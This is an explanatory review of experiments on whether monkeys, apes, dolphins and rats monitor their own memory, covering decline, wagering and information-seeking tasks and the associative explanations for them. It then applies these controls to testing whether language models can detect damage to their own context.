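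Templer also tested whether the monkeys declined trials because they seemed odd, since a missing sample and a 96-second wait are both unusual. In some trials, the experimenter lifted the cup a second time to show the raisins again, which was odd but should help memory. If oddness caused the monkeys to decline, they should have declined more of these tests than ordinary ones, but they declined 33% of them, compared with 56% of ordinary ones. Their accuracy on forced tests also improved on average, although one of the six did worse.

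The decline option can also miss an ability that an animal has, because a subject can't report a problem that doesn't exist yet. In 2008 Suda-King found no evidence that orangutans could monitor their memory in a similar test with two cups. The orangutans saw food go under one cup, then decided whether to take the test, and then the experimenter slid the cups to new places. Templer points out that any confusion caused by the movement came too late to affect the decision.

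### Judgements before and during the test

A judgement is prospective if the animal makes it before seeing the test, as in Hampton's experiment, and concurrent if the test is already in view. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018) used concurrent judgements to study memory for order, a more complex kind of memory. Six monkeys each saw five images in a row, drawn at random from 6,000, and then had to choose which of two of them had come first. The monkey could see both images while deciding whether to decline the test, but touching them did nothing until it had accepted, which makes response competition unlikely.

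The monkeys were more accurate when more images had come between the two being tested, and they declined these easier tests less often. They were also more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take. Since the images were random, the monkeys could not tell from their appearance how far apart they had been in the list. The monkeys seem to have been sensitive to how well they remembered the relation between two events, whereas earlier experiments had tested only memory for single items.

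One remaining cue was the monkey's own hesitation, which an onlooker could also see. The monkeys took an average of 1,565 milliseconds to decline and 1,367 to accept, so a monkey might have declined because it noticed that it was being slow. Templer and colleagues reject this explanation because the rate of declining varied with the number of images in between, but response times did not. They suggest that the monkeys were slower to decline because it takes longer to establish that a memory is absent than to find one that is present. Their argument is reasonable, but with only six monkeys they could have missed a real variation in response times.

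Brown and colleagues compared the two kinds of judgement directly. Eight monkeys did a matching task like Hampton's, with two food pellets for a correct answer and one for declining the test. In some sessions they chose whether to take the test before the four test pictures appeared, and in others they chose with the pictures in view but not yet active. A monkey that declines everything, or nothing, cannot show whether it is monitoring its memory, so the researchers changed the number of touches needed to collect the sure reward whenever a monkey declined more than 70% or fewer than 30% of tests. They did this only between sessions, so it could not affect which tests a monkey declined within a session.

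The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on forced tests in both conditions. The advantage was larger when they chose with the test in view (concurrent judgements), averaging 2.3 times its standard deviation across monkeys, compared with 1.6 times when they chose before seeing the test (prospective judgements). Accuracy on forced tests did not differ significantly between the conditions, so the monkeys apparently remembered equally well in both but chose better when they could see the test.

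Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to two memory signals. Working memory holds the sample in mind during the delay and is available before and during the test. Familiarity, the sense of having seen something recently, arises only when the picture reappears. A monkey that chooses before seeing the test has to rely mainly on working memory, while one that chooses with the test in view can also compare how familiar the pictures are. Using both signals should make its choices better but slower, and the monkeys did take longer when the test was in view.

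The researchers repeated the comparison with 11 monkeys, but instead of declining the test, a monkey could look at the sample again before taking it. The advantage of chosen over forced tests was again larger when the test was in view. The result did not depend on whether the monkeys had to remember a photograph or the position of a red dot on the screen.

The result with dots is hard to explain by familiarity, because the same four positions came up on every trial. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what familiarity means for a location. They also note that the decision times may be longer only because a monkey that already knows which picture it wants is looking for it on the screen. Seeing the test helps monkeys choose, but the experiments do not establish what they gain from it. Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025) returned to the question in *Prospective and concurrent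 metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*.

Prospective judgements are more convincing evidence that a report depends on something internal, because they remove every cue in the test itself. They can also lower the subject's accuracy, because the subject has less to go on. Brown and colleagues accept that monkeys probably learn by ordinary association when declining is the better choice. They consider this compatible with monitoring as long as the monkey associates declining with its own mental state.

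Studies of brain damage also suggest that a memory and a judgement about it are separate. Subias and colleagues cite several studies in which monkeys with damage to a region of the prefrontal cortex remembered or perceived something but behaved as if they did not. Their review reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their own cognitive processes, but the evidence for capuchin monkeys remains unclear.

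### Wagering

When an animal declines a test, the experimenter can't tell whether it would have answered correctly, so experiments with a decline option need forced trials. Wagering experiments avoid this problem because the animal answers every question and then bets on its answer.

Kornell, Son and Terrace showed rhesus monkeys six pictures, then a set of nine that included one of the six. The monkey touched the picture it recognised and then chose between two icons. Choosing the high-confidence icon earned a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while choosing the low-confidence icon earned a small reward either way. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

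The payoffs are the same as with a decline option, but every trial now yields both an answer and a judgement about it. The experimenter can compare how often the animal bets high after correct answers with how often it does so after errors. If a monkey bets high after 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its errors, its bets carry information about its accuracy. If it bets high 80% of the time in both cases, its bets reflect only a general tendency to bet high.

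Response competition cannot explain a bet placed after the animal answers, because the bet no longer competes with the possible answers. But Subias and colleagues note that such a bet can draw on sensations from the test, possibly including how quickly the animal responded. Having the animal bet before the test prevents this. Even then, its judgement can depend on features of the stimuli. Ferrigno (2019) found that monkeys' confidence, like humans', depends at least partly on how perceptually salient the stimuli are.

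### Seeking information

An animal can also show that it lacks information by looking for it. In the tubes task, which Call and Carpenter introduced in 2001, an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, and on some trials a screen blocks the animal's view of the hiding. The animal can bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans look more often when they have not seen the food go in, and Hampton, Zivin and Murray found the same in rhesus monkeys in 2004.

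The task needs little training and resembles ordinary foraging, but its results can be explained in other ways. An animal might search by habit until it sees food, whether or not it knows where the food is. It should then look equally often in both cases, or at least cut back equally when looking takes more effort. When experimenters made looking harder, apes looked much less if they had seen where the food went but still looked often if they had not. Apes that could use sound to find food also looked less after hearing it rattle in a tube, even though they had not seen it.

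Response competition is harder to exclude here, because an ape that doesn't know where the food is may look around because it has no strong urge to pick any tube. Call tested this idea by offering better food, which should make an ape more eager to choose at once and so less likely to look. But the apes looked more often, even when they had already seen where the food was. Subias and colleagues caution that this result is not conclusive, since apes may enjoy looking at good food.

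## How cue-reading can imitate memory monitoring in animals

An animal that declines the tests it would fail must have some information about which ones those are, but this information need not come from its memory. A dolphin can use the pitch of a tone, and a monkey can use how slowly it responds. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), Hampton calls such mechanisms public because an onlooker could use the same information. A private mechanism depends on the subject's privileged access to its own cognitive states.

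Hampton gives an example of each. Suppose a colleague asks a psychologist whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. She tries to recall it, and she knows better than the colleague whether she has succeeded. If a friend instead asks whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, she can say yes without trying to recall anything, because she is an expert and six-year-olds ask simple questions. The friend knows this too and could predict her success about as well as she could.

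### Four explanations for the same behaviour

According to Hampton, at least four kinds of mechanism can make an animal decline difficult tests: learned associations with cues in the environment, learned associations with cues in the animal's own behaviour, competition between responses, and introspection.

Environmental cues could explain why the dolphin in the 1995 experiment declined the difficult tones just below 2,100 hertz. Hampton suggests testing this by moving the task to a new range, where the dolphin would have to tell 3,100 hertz from tones between 2,200 and 3,099. If it was responding to its own uncertainty, it should decline the difficult new tones immediately, but if it had only learned which tones to avoid, it would have to learn the new ones by trial and error.

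An animal's own hesitation can also serve as a cue. Hampton has often seen monkeys look back and forth between the pictures in a matching test. This need not mean that they know they are uncertain, since an animal with no ready answer will take longer to respond anyway. But if its slow answers often go unrewarded, the animal could learn to decline whenever it is slow.

The wagering experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace does not rule out cue-reading. Their monkeys' betting transferred from perceptual tests to a memory test, so the monkeys had not merely learned which stimuli were hard. But they answered more slowly when they were wrong and when they then bet low. A habit of betting low after a slow answer would transfer to any task in which slow answers tend to be wrong.

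Hesitation might also explain a 1998 result from Smith and colleagues, who had two monkeys judge whether an image had been on a list. Both monkeys declined to answer most often when the image had not been on the list. This made sense for Abel, who often got these trials wrong, but Baker usually got them right. Hampton proposes checking whether Baker was slow on these trials despite being accurate. If he was, his decisions to decline probably depended on his response times. Cases like Baker's are especially useful because the cue and the animal's actual ability predict different choices.

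Response competition requires only that the animal have a weaker urge to answer when it doesn't know, so it doesn't need to learn any cue. In the tubes task, rhesus monkeys had two seconds to look through a clear screen before they could choose. After that they could either look or choose, so Hampton considers response competition a possible explanation.

*Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (2024) varied the effort of looking, as earlier experiments had with apes, to test whether the monkeys looked only out of learned habit. Nine monkeys looked selectively. Five of these tended to look less when looking took more effort and they already knew the location, and the difference was statistically significant in three. All five still looked often when they needed to. The monkeys differed a great deal, so the result is evidence against simple association in some of them but not in the group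 as a whole.

Introspection could take several forms. A memory might produce something like a flag, which indicates that the memory is present but not what it contains. The monkey might instead try to retrieve the picture and judge how vivid it is, or try to remember seeing it. No behaviour reveals introspection directly, so Hampton argues for it by eliminating the alternatives. The table gives Hampton's assessment of six sets of experiments.

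| Experiment | Environmental cues | Behavioural cues | Response competition | Introspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin classifying tones (1995) | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Monkeys remembering lists (1998) | ruled out | possible | possible | possible |
| Apes and monkeys searching tubes (2001, 2004) | unlikely | unlikely | possible | possible |
| Monkeys choosing before a memory test (2001) | ruled out | unlikely | ruled out | possible |
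| Rats judging the length of a noise (2007) | possible | unlikely | ruled out | possible |
| Monkeys wagering on answers (2007) | ruled out | possible | ruled out | possible |

Hampton's own 2001 experiment comes closest to ruling out cue-reading, but does not quite do so. A monkey might recognise from its posture or general arousal whether it was in an attentive state, and decline the memory test when it was not. This explanation requires the sample itself to trigger the attentive state, because the monkeys also declined when no sample had appeared.

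### A fixed value for declining

Smith, Beran and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2008 that applies even to Hampton's experiment, although Smith's earlier work had done much to establish the idea of animal metacognition. They assumed that each available response has a strength and that the animal makes the strongest one. Declining has earned rewards in the past, so it has a modest strength that stays the same for every stimulus. The ordinary answers are strong for easy stimuli and weak for difficult ones. The animal therefore declines difficult trials, where declining is the strongest response.

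Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, fitted such a model to a macaque that had to judge whether a box of white pixels was sparse or dense. The boxes had 60 density levels, with the boundary between levels 30 and 31. The monkey earned food for a correct answer and had to wait after a wrong one. It could also skip to the next trial, with no food and no wait. Over about 3,000 trials, it mostly skipped those near the boundary.

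Suppose the strength of the answer "sparse" starts at 1 for the sparsest box and falls exponentially, and "dense" does the same from the other end. If *x* is the distance from the relevant end, *k* is the rate of the fall and *θ* is the fixed strength of skipping, the two strengths are equal when

$$e^{-kx}=\theta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x=\frac{\ln(1/\theta)}{k}$$

Smith and colleagues found that *k* = 0.101 and *θ* = 0.108 fitted best. With these values, *x* is about 22, so the simulated monkey answers when a box seems to lie within 22 levels of either end and skips the 16 or so levels in between. The model also includes random errors in perceiving density, which make the change from answering to skipping gradual. Its predictions for the three responses at all 60 levels differed from the monkey's choices by less than two percentage points on average.

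Crystal and Foote's *Metacognition in animals* (2009) extends this explanation to memory by replacing density with the strength of a memory trace, which fades during the delay. Suppose the animal takes a test only when the trace is stronger than 0.2. After a short delay, the trace is always 0.8, so the animal takes every test. After a long delay, random variation leaves it at 0.4 on half the trials and 0.1 on the other half. If the animal is right 90% of the time with the stronger trace and 30% with the weaker one, it will get 60% of forced tests right. When it can decline, it will skip half the tests and get 90% of the rest right.

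This simple rule reproduces two of Hampton's main findings without any reference to knowing or not knowing. The simulated animal declines more often after long delays and is more accurate on tests it chooses to take. The rule also reproduces the response to missing samples, because an animal with no memory trace will decline.

Crystal and Foote also accept this explanation for their own 2007 experiment, which had seemed to show metacognition in rats. The rats heard a noise lasting 2 to 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long. They earned six food pellets for a correct answer or three for declining. They declined intermediate durations most often, and their accuracy on these fell further when they had to take the test. A fixed value for declining produces both effects.

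Other researchers reached similar conclusions with different models. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti reproduced the rats' results with a behavioural economic model built on familiar principles of learning. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, used reinforcement learning, in which a simulated animal gradually learns how much reward to expect from each response to each stimulus. According to Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, Le Pelley's model reproduces the main results from the rats, from Hampton's monkeys and from several other experiments. The model matters even if it isn't a correct theory of learning because, as Crystal argues, researchers can't treat a pattern of behaviour as proof of metacognition if a system without metacognition can produce it.

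However, the associative case is stronger for perception than for memory. Any onlooker can observe the pixel density and the length of the noise, so a rule based on them would be cue-reading. Nobody watching one of Hampton's monkeys can see its memory trace. If a fixed rule makes the monkey decline when the trace is weak, its choice depends on an internal signal that varies with its own condition, which is monitoring in the sense used here. Crystal and Foote do not consider this enough for metacognition, which they hold requires a secondary representation, one that represents the animal's memory. The trace is a primary representation of the sample. Their model therefore challenges the claim that monkeys have thoughts about their memories, but it does not show that an onlooker could have predicted which tests the monkeys would decline.

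### Delayed feedback, transfer and fit

Defenders of animal metacognition have tried to remove the conditions that associative learning needs. In most experiments the animal learns at once whether its answer was right, so it can associate each stimulus and response with a reward or a penalty. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2006) and Couchman and colleagues (2010) gave monkeys feedback only after a block of trials, which made it hard to tell which responses had earned the rewards. The monkeys still used the uncertainty response adaptively. In some experiments the uncertainty response also brought no reward of its own, which answers the objection that monkeys choose it only because it was rewarded before.

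Delayed feedback weakens the associative explanation but doesn't eliminate it. A response that is usually correct tends to occur in blocks with more rewards, so an animal could still learn something from the totals over many blocks. Le Pelley's paper responds to Couchman and colleagues' experiment. Crystal also argues that a fixed value for declining can account for such results. For example, the macaque in the pixel experiment earned nothing by skipping, and the model still fitted its choices.

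Transfer to new tasks is good evidence that an animal has not just learned which stimuli are difficult. But giving the decline response a fixed value also produces transfer, because that value does not depend on the stimulus. Crystal and Foote conclude that many experiments were well designed to detect rules tied to particular stimuli but could not detect a rule that works for all of them.

Smith and colleagues reply that a good fit proves much less than many researchers think. They complain that reviewers have recommended rejecting papers because an associative model fitted the data. But in another model with the same number of adjustable parameters, the macaque monitors its uncertainty. The macaque sets a confidence limit on each side of the boundary and skips any trial that seems to fall between them. If these limits are at about levels 23 and 38, it skips almost the same boxes as it would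 under the associative model. The two models then predict almost the same choices, so how often the macaque skips each density cannot show which model is right.

Other evidence is needed to distinguish cue-reading from memory monitoring. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, judge that associative mechanisms explain some of the field's important results poorly. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, cites an experiment in which rhesus monkeys had to handle a competing mental task. The extra task impaired their metacognitive judgements more than the primary judgements those were about. If declining depended only on how weak the ordinary answers were, both kinds of judgement should have suffered together, unless the extra task also changed the value of declining.

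Results from capuchin monkeys are also hard to explain by cue-reading alone. Hampton cites several studies in which capuchins behaved metacognitively much less often than rhesus monkeys. In one, six capuchins did a density task. One version let them decline difficult trials, and another rewarded them for classifying the same stimuli as "middle". They learned to use the "middle" response but rarely declined. If declining were just a learned response to stimuli of intermediate density, they should have learned to do both. Crystal cautions that failing to find metacognition in a species does not show that the species lacks it, and points to later work with capuchins that gave different results under different conditions.

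### Seven explanations for looking again

Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2015) compared several explanations in *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys*. They developed a computer version of the information-seeking task in which a monkey could take a memory test immediately or see the answer again first. Looking again takes time, so it is useful only if the monkey's memory is poor.

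One of the seven hypotheses, postural mediation, comes from much older research on memory. Hunter showed animals which of several doors had food behind it, then made them wait before they could approach. Some succeeded by keeping their bodies pointed at the correct door. An animal that relied on posture instead of memory might need to look again simply because it had moved.

The table sets out why a monkey would look again under each hypothesis, and what should happen if that hypothesis is correct.

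| Hypothesis | Why the monkey looks again | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cue association | It notices its own hesitation | Looking is no longer selective if the monkey chooses before anything can make it hesitate |
| Rote response learning | It has learned to look on certain types of trial | It needs new training when the conditions change |
| Expectancy violation | Something unexpected has happened | Any surprise increases looking, even if memory is intact |
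| Response competition | It has no strong urge to give an answer | Looking is no longer selective if the monkey chooses before it can answer |
| Generalised search | It searches by habit until it finds what it wants | It looks about equally often whether its memory is good or poor |
| Postural mediation | It has lost the position that marked the answer | Looking depends on whether it has moved |
| Memory monitoring | Its memory is weak | It looks more when memory is poor for any reason, even on otherwise identical trials |

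Basile and colleagues' results supported only the memory-monitoring hypothesis. Monkeys asked to see the answer more often when their memory was poor, whether the researchers had manipulated it or it had varied naturally. The natural variation is particularly informative because a monkey that has learned a rule about types of trial, or that responds to surprises, has no reason to treat two trials differently if they have the same events and the same delay. Basile and colleagues also found limited evidence that the monkeys monitored how easily a memory came to mind.

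Other information-seeking experiments also count against generalised search, a habit of searching until food comes into view. Marsh (2019) notes that animals look for hidden food more often when a mistake would have worse consequences, or when more time has passed since the food was hidden. Such a habit would not explain either change.

The study does not rule out every associative explanation, because the monkeys could have learned to use weak memory as a cue. Basile and colleagues conclude that monkeys can use the strength of a memory as a cue for seeking information. This is compatible with a fixed threshold of the kind Crystal and Foote describe, as long as the threshold applies to memory strength. But the experiment makes it unlikely that the monkeys were relying on hesitation, surprise or other signs that an observer could have used.

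### Disturbing the prefrontal cortex

Experimenters can also interfere with an animal's brain and see whether its confidence changes while its accuracy stays the same. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022) tested four macaques on perception and memory, and stimulated a prefrontal region, area 46d, in two of them (*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*).

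In the perception task, a monkey saw two pictures and had to touch the one with the higher or lower resolution, depending on its training. It then had to keep its hand on the picture for an unpredictable time to earn a possible reward, but could give up at any point. The researchers used the time it was willing to wait as a measure of its confidence. In the stimulation experiment, they delivered a single magnetic pulse either 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared or 100 milliseconds after the monkey chose, and used sham trials for comparison.

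With sham stimulation, both monkeys waited longer after correct answers than after errors. This difference disappeared when a real pulse came during the judgement. Metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from errors given how good the animal is at the task, also fell in both monkeys. Their accuracy, response times and average waiting times did not change significantly. A pulse after the choice had no such effect. The monkeys could apparently still compare the pictures but had lost some of the information about whether their answers were right.

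Cai and colleagues then asked whether the monkeys had begun to rely on a cue. Slower answers were more likely to be wrong in every condition, so the monkeys could always have used response time this way. Normally, however, response time had no detectable relation to how long they waited. After real stimulation during the judgement, they tended to wait less when they had answered slowly. The correlation between response time and waiting time was −0.195, significantly different from that in the sham condition.

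The researchers suggest that the monkeys might have switched to using response time because the stimulation had impaired their usual way of judging confidence. If so, the same behaviour can depend on monitoring in one condition and cue-reading in another, and a subject might rely on cues most when its internal signal is damaged. But a correlation of −0.195 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in waiting time, so response time was at most a small part of what the monkeys used. It may also have always had a weak influence, which became detectable only when a stronger signal was gone. The switch is plausible but not established, because only two monkeys were stimulated and the pulse may have reached neighbouring regions.

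### Uncertainty about the world

In *Meta-cognition in animals: A skeptical look* (2008), the philosopher Peter Carruthers makes an objection that would apply even if researchers excluded every external cue. He argues that uncertainty can be first-order, meaning that it concerns the world and not the animal's own mind. A monkey might believe weakly that there are raisins under the left cup and strongly that there is one under the sliding panel. If it chooses the panel, it is acting on the strengths of those two beliefs and doesn't also need to believe that it has forgotten where the raisins are.

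This objection differs from the claim that animals have only learned to avoid certain stimuli. Smith and colleagues quote Carruthers and Ritchie (2012) as concluding that the research as a whole can't be explained as simple conditioned responses. An animal could weigh probabilities and rewards in a sophisticated way and still have no concept of its own knowledge. It might feel uneasy about a choice without recognising that the unease is related to memory.

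Hampton's design makes a first-order explanation harder, though not impossible. The monkeys decided whether to take the test before the four pictures appeared, so they could not have been comparing weak beliefs about which picture was correct. They could still have had a belief about the world, that touching the test icon was likely to lead to food. But the icon looked the same on every trial, so the strength of this belief would have had to vary with the state of the monkey's memory.

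Another reply draws on cases in which an animal's confidence changes but its ability does not. Besides the stimulation experiment, Hampton (2019) cites work by Ferrigno and colleagues in which monkeys were more confident about high-contrast images, though contrast did not affect their accuracy. Here the animal's confidence must depend on something other than the information behind its answer, but that still does not require a concept of mind. *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020), which argues that human metacognition has cultural origins, accepts that the effects of disabling prefrontal regions suggest some kind of second-order computation. It adds that animals may perform this computation automatically and acquire it through simple reinforcement learning.

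Hampton replies with a less demanding account of memory monitoring. A private signal can enter into ordinary associations just as a light or a tone can, but it is interesting because only the animal has access to it. On this view, monkeys could be monitoring their memories even if Carruthers is right that they have no thoughts about their own minds.

### What researchers agree on

Researchers largely agree that apes and rhesus monkeys decline tests, seek information and place bets in ways that fit what they know. Many now attribute this behaviour to metacognition. In 2009 Hampton thought that public mechanisms could explain most or all of the evidence, but by 2019 he had concluded that some metacognition in monkeys is introspective. Smith and colleagues cite several other groups who consider metacognition well established in rhesus monkeys. Evidence for pigeons, dogs and capuchins is weaker,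 and the case for rats remains disputed because the fixed-value model fits their results so well.

Crystal thinks metacognition in animals is possible but does not accept that a growing consensus settles the matter. Researchers have yet to specify, step by step, how metacognition would process information. A computational model of it would let them look for an experiment where its predictions about behaviour differ from those of the associative models.

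## Which surface cues a language model can use, and how to rule them out

A monkey in a memory test can use what it sees and does during the experiment and what its rewards have taught it. A language model can use more, because anything in its context window can serve as a cue and it has learned from human writing what tends to go wrong in long conversations.

The table lists nine such cues, each with its closest counterpart from the animal experiments and its main control. Most belong to Hampton's class of environmental cues.

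| Cue | Why a report that follows it is often right | Closest animal cue | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | Longer contexts tend to be more damaged | Environmental: the length of the delay | Same length, different damage |
| Number of turns | Errors build up over a conversation | Environmental: the number of pictures on a list | Same content in more or fewer turns |
| Stated budget | The software prints how full the window is | Environmental: a noise that often comes before a failure | No count, or a false one |
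| Messy or contradictory content | Such content often causes errors | Environmental: a surprising event during a trial | Same damage, different appearance |
| Task difficulty | Models fail hard questions more often | Environmental: a tone near the boundary between high and low | Same questions in intact and damaged contexts |
| The model's own visible mistakes | Early errors tend to spread into later replies | Behavioural: the animal's own hesitation | Ask before any output, or hide earlier output |
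| Wording of the question | People ask about problems more often when there are some | Response competition: one response is stronger from the start | Neutral and reversed wording |
| Signs of a test | Researchers who ask about damage have often caused it | Environmental: the experimenter's eyes | Sham trials |
| Human writing about tiredness and long documents | People get worse at long tasks, and so do models | A habit from earlier training | Unfamiliar kinds of damage |

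The last cue has no close parallel in animals. A monkey has to learn from its own failures that long delays are bad for memory, but a model can learn the equivalent rule from what people have written. Its reports may then be right for reasons any observer could give, like the prediction by Hampton's psychologist that she can answer a six-year-old's question.

### Labels made from a model's own activity

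Even a task that researchers build from a model's hidden states may not require the model to monitor them. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted a method from neuroscience called neurofeedback, in which people see a live score computed from their brain activity. Their sentences came from ETHICS, a collection of short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. They made a label for each sentence as follows:

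1. They ran the sentence through the model and averaged the hidden states of its tokens at one layer, which gives a single vector *h*.
2. They measured how far *h* extends along a chosen direction *w*.
3. They gave the sentence the label 1 if this value was above the median *θ* for that direction, and 0 otherwise.

In symbols, the label is

$$y=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w\cdot h \ge \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

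The model then received a series of sentences with their labels and had to give the label of a new one. The prompt described the label as a score of "the activation of your brain" and did not explain how the researchers had computed it.

One choice of *w* was the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most, ranked from most variation to least. Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It learned the morality direction fastest and did better on the early principal components than on the later ones. A simple classifier with full access to the hidden states did much better than the model on the same labels. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their own activity.

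But suppose that sentences about helping strangers mostly have the label 1 and sentences about stealing mostly have the label 0. A model, or any reader, can then predict the label of a new sentence by judging whether it describes something good. The labels come from hidden states, but those states reflect what the sentence says.

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They first trained a linear classifier on only the input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before any layer has processed them. These vectors identify the words but contain nothing that the model has computed about them. In each run, they drew 500 sentences, trained the classifier on 100 to 400 of them and tested it on the rest. They did 100 runs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 50 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The classifier matched the models' own predictions and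 was almost perfect on the first principal component. This matters because most of the components had little to do with morality, which had made the models' success on them seem harder to explain by the meaning of the sentences.

Singh and colleagues then separated the labels from the meaning, so that a model could succeed only by using its internal representation. The models' accuracy fell to near the majority baseline, which is the score for always giving the more common label (50% if two labels are equally common). The original set-up also had fewer sentences than the hidden states have dimensions, so many different directions fit the labels equally well. They therefore repeated the test with more sentences on a Qwen model with a longer context window, and got the same pattern.

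The classifier shows that a model could have done the task without privileged access, but not that it did. The drop after relabelling is better evidence of what the models were doing, but relabelling is a severe test, since a model might have access to some meaningful features of its own activity and still be unable to report an arbitrary one. Li and colleagues don't claim that their method reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

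A related experiment shows that manipulating a model's internal state does not settle the question by itself. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models statements that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as that Fiat, rather than Nissan, makes the Infiniti QX. They measured which answer was more prominent in the hidden states, and found that the models could often predict this from labelled examples. The predictions shifted when the researchers inserted a hidden state for the competing answer without changing the text.

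Singh and colleagues found that a linear classifier did as well or better using only the embeddings of the two names, perhaps because some names are much more common than others. They argue that the model may compute its prediction from the two names, in which case the insertion only disturbs that computation. A report of degradation therefore has to correspond to the damage, not just change when the hidden states do.

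### Separating damage from its appearance

In ordinary use, a context that looks damaged usually is, so a model that only reads surface cues can appear to be monitoring its context. Suppose an experimenter tests 100 short contexts, of which 10 are damaged, and 100 long ones, of which 80 are damaged. A model that reports damage in every long context and no short one is right in 170 of the 200 cases, or 85%. If the experimenter instead damages half of the contexts at each length, the same model is right only 50% of the time.

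A good design therefore varies damage and appearance separately:

| | Looks fine | Looks bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Intact** | Short, tidy text with a full cache | Long or messy text that leaves accuracy unchanged |
| **Damaged** | The same tidy text with cache entries deleted | The same messy text with cache entries deleted |

Monitoring should make the reports differ between the rows, and cue-reading should make them differ between the columns. Many models may do both, and the design can measure how much each contributes. Singh and colleagues recommend the same approach for testing whether a model detects interference with its hidden states or only detects that they have become unusually large. A researcher can test the model on large hidden states without interference, and on interference that leaves the size of the states unchanged.

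The experimenter has to use paired runs to confirm that each cell contains what it should, because text that looks harmless may reduce accuracy, and deleting a few cache entries may make no difference. To test the number of turns, an experimenter can split the same text into 5 messages or 50, but the split may also cause real damage, since models often do worse when information arrives over several turns.

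Stated token budgets are easier to rule out. The experimenter can remove the token count or replace it with a false one. If the stated count is 90% of the window when the window is only 20% full, and the model then reports trouble, its report came from the number. A false count may still override a real internal signal, so removing the count is the better test of whether such a signal exists.

Researchers can rule out task difficulty as a cue by asking the same questions with a full cache and a damaged one. A model may well predict that it will probably fail to find an answer because the question is obscure, and the prediction will often be correct. This prediction does not depend on the model's context, so it should be the same in both conditions.

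Deleting cache entries requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have. These users can still degrade one context more than another of the same length, for example by moving the key passage from the end of a document to the middle, or by replacing filler with passages that resemble the answer. But the texts then differ, and a reader who knows that models miss things in the middle could guess which version is more degraded.

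### Reports before and after output

Once a damaged model has written something, its mistakes are part of the text, and it can detect them as any reader could. Similarly, a monkey might notice that it is answering slowly.

This was the weakness of an experiment in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025). A model was asked to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Comşa and Shanahan counted a correct answer as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because the temperature had affected the sentence and the sentence had affected the answer. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that by this definition, a patient who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer would also be introspecting.

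In the researchers' own version of the experiment, a request for a "crazy" sentence led models to report a high temperature. Three of the four models also reported a high temperature more often after writing about a unicorn or a murloc (a video game creature) than after writing about an elephant. When the researchers compared only clearly low and clearly high temperatures, the models judged their own sentences no better than chance.

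The simplest control is to ask for the report before the model writes anything else. The experimenter damages the cache, asks about the context, and takes the first token of the answer. Models that reason in writing need special care, because the reasoning is also output. A model may try in its reasoning to recall a fact, fail, and then report that its context is damaged. This report could be useful to whoever runs the model, but anyone who read the reasoning could have made it. *Looking Inward*, a study of whether models can predict their own behaviour, did not allow written reasoning.

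A model that reports on its context before seeing a question, as a monkey might choose before seeing the test, may miss damage that it could have detected while working on the question. An experimenter can allow for this by asking for the report after the model has processed the question but before it answers.

Another option is to let the model work and then hide its output. In an experiment described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between products such as condos and refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. The choices for each person followed five random attribute weights, which the model was never shown. The researchers then asked the model in a new conversation how much each attribute mattered. Its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. The model could not have inferred these weights from its earlier choices,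 which were no longer in view, or from common sense, because the weights were random. Models without the training gave answers unrelated to the weights.

However, Plunkett and colleagues asked about lasting preferences, which survive a move to a new conversation. Because damage to a context doesn't survive that move, the experimenter has to keep the damaged context and remove only the replies that reveal the damage. Removing them may repair some of the damage, since models often do better without their own earlier mistakes. Paired runs can show how much damage is left.

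The experimenter can also swap the model's replies between a damaged run and an intact one. If the model then reports trouble in whichever run contains the damaged run's replies, it was basing its reports on the replies. The pasted mistakes can cause damage themselves, so the experimenter needs to measure the damage again here too.

### Wording and signs of a test

"Have you lost track of anything?" suggests a different answer from "Is everything still clear?" A model that tends to agree with the question will seem observant when its context is damaged and the question mentions damage. Reversing the question can separate this tendency from the model's judgement. Let *s* be how strongly the model leans towards "damaged" and *b* how strongly it leans towards saying yes, both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). If the two simply add up, the log-odds of a yes are

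$$L_{\text{damaged?}} = b+s, \qquad L_{\text{intact?}} = b-s$$

and half the difference between them is *s*. Suppose the log-odds of a yes are 1.5 when the experimenter asks whether the context is damaged and 1.1 when the question is whether it is intact. Then *s* is only 0.2 and *b* is 1.3. The model would say yes about 82% of the time to the first question, but almost entirely because it tends to say yes.

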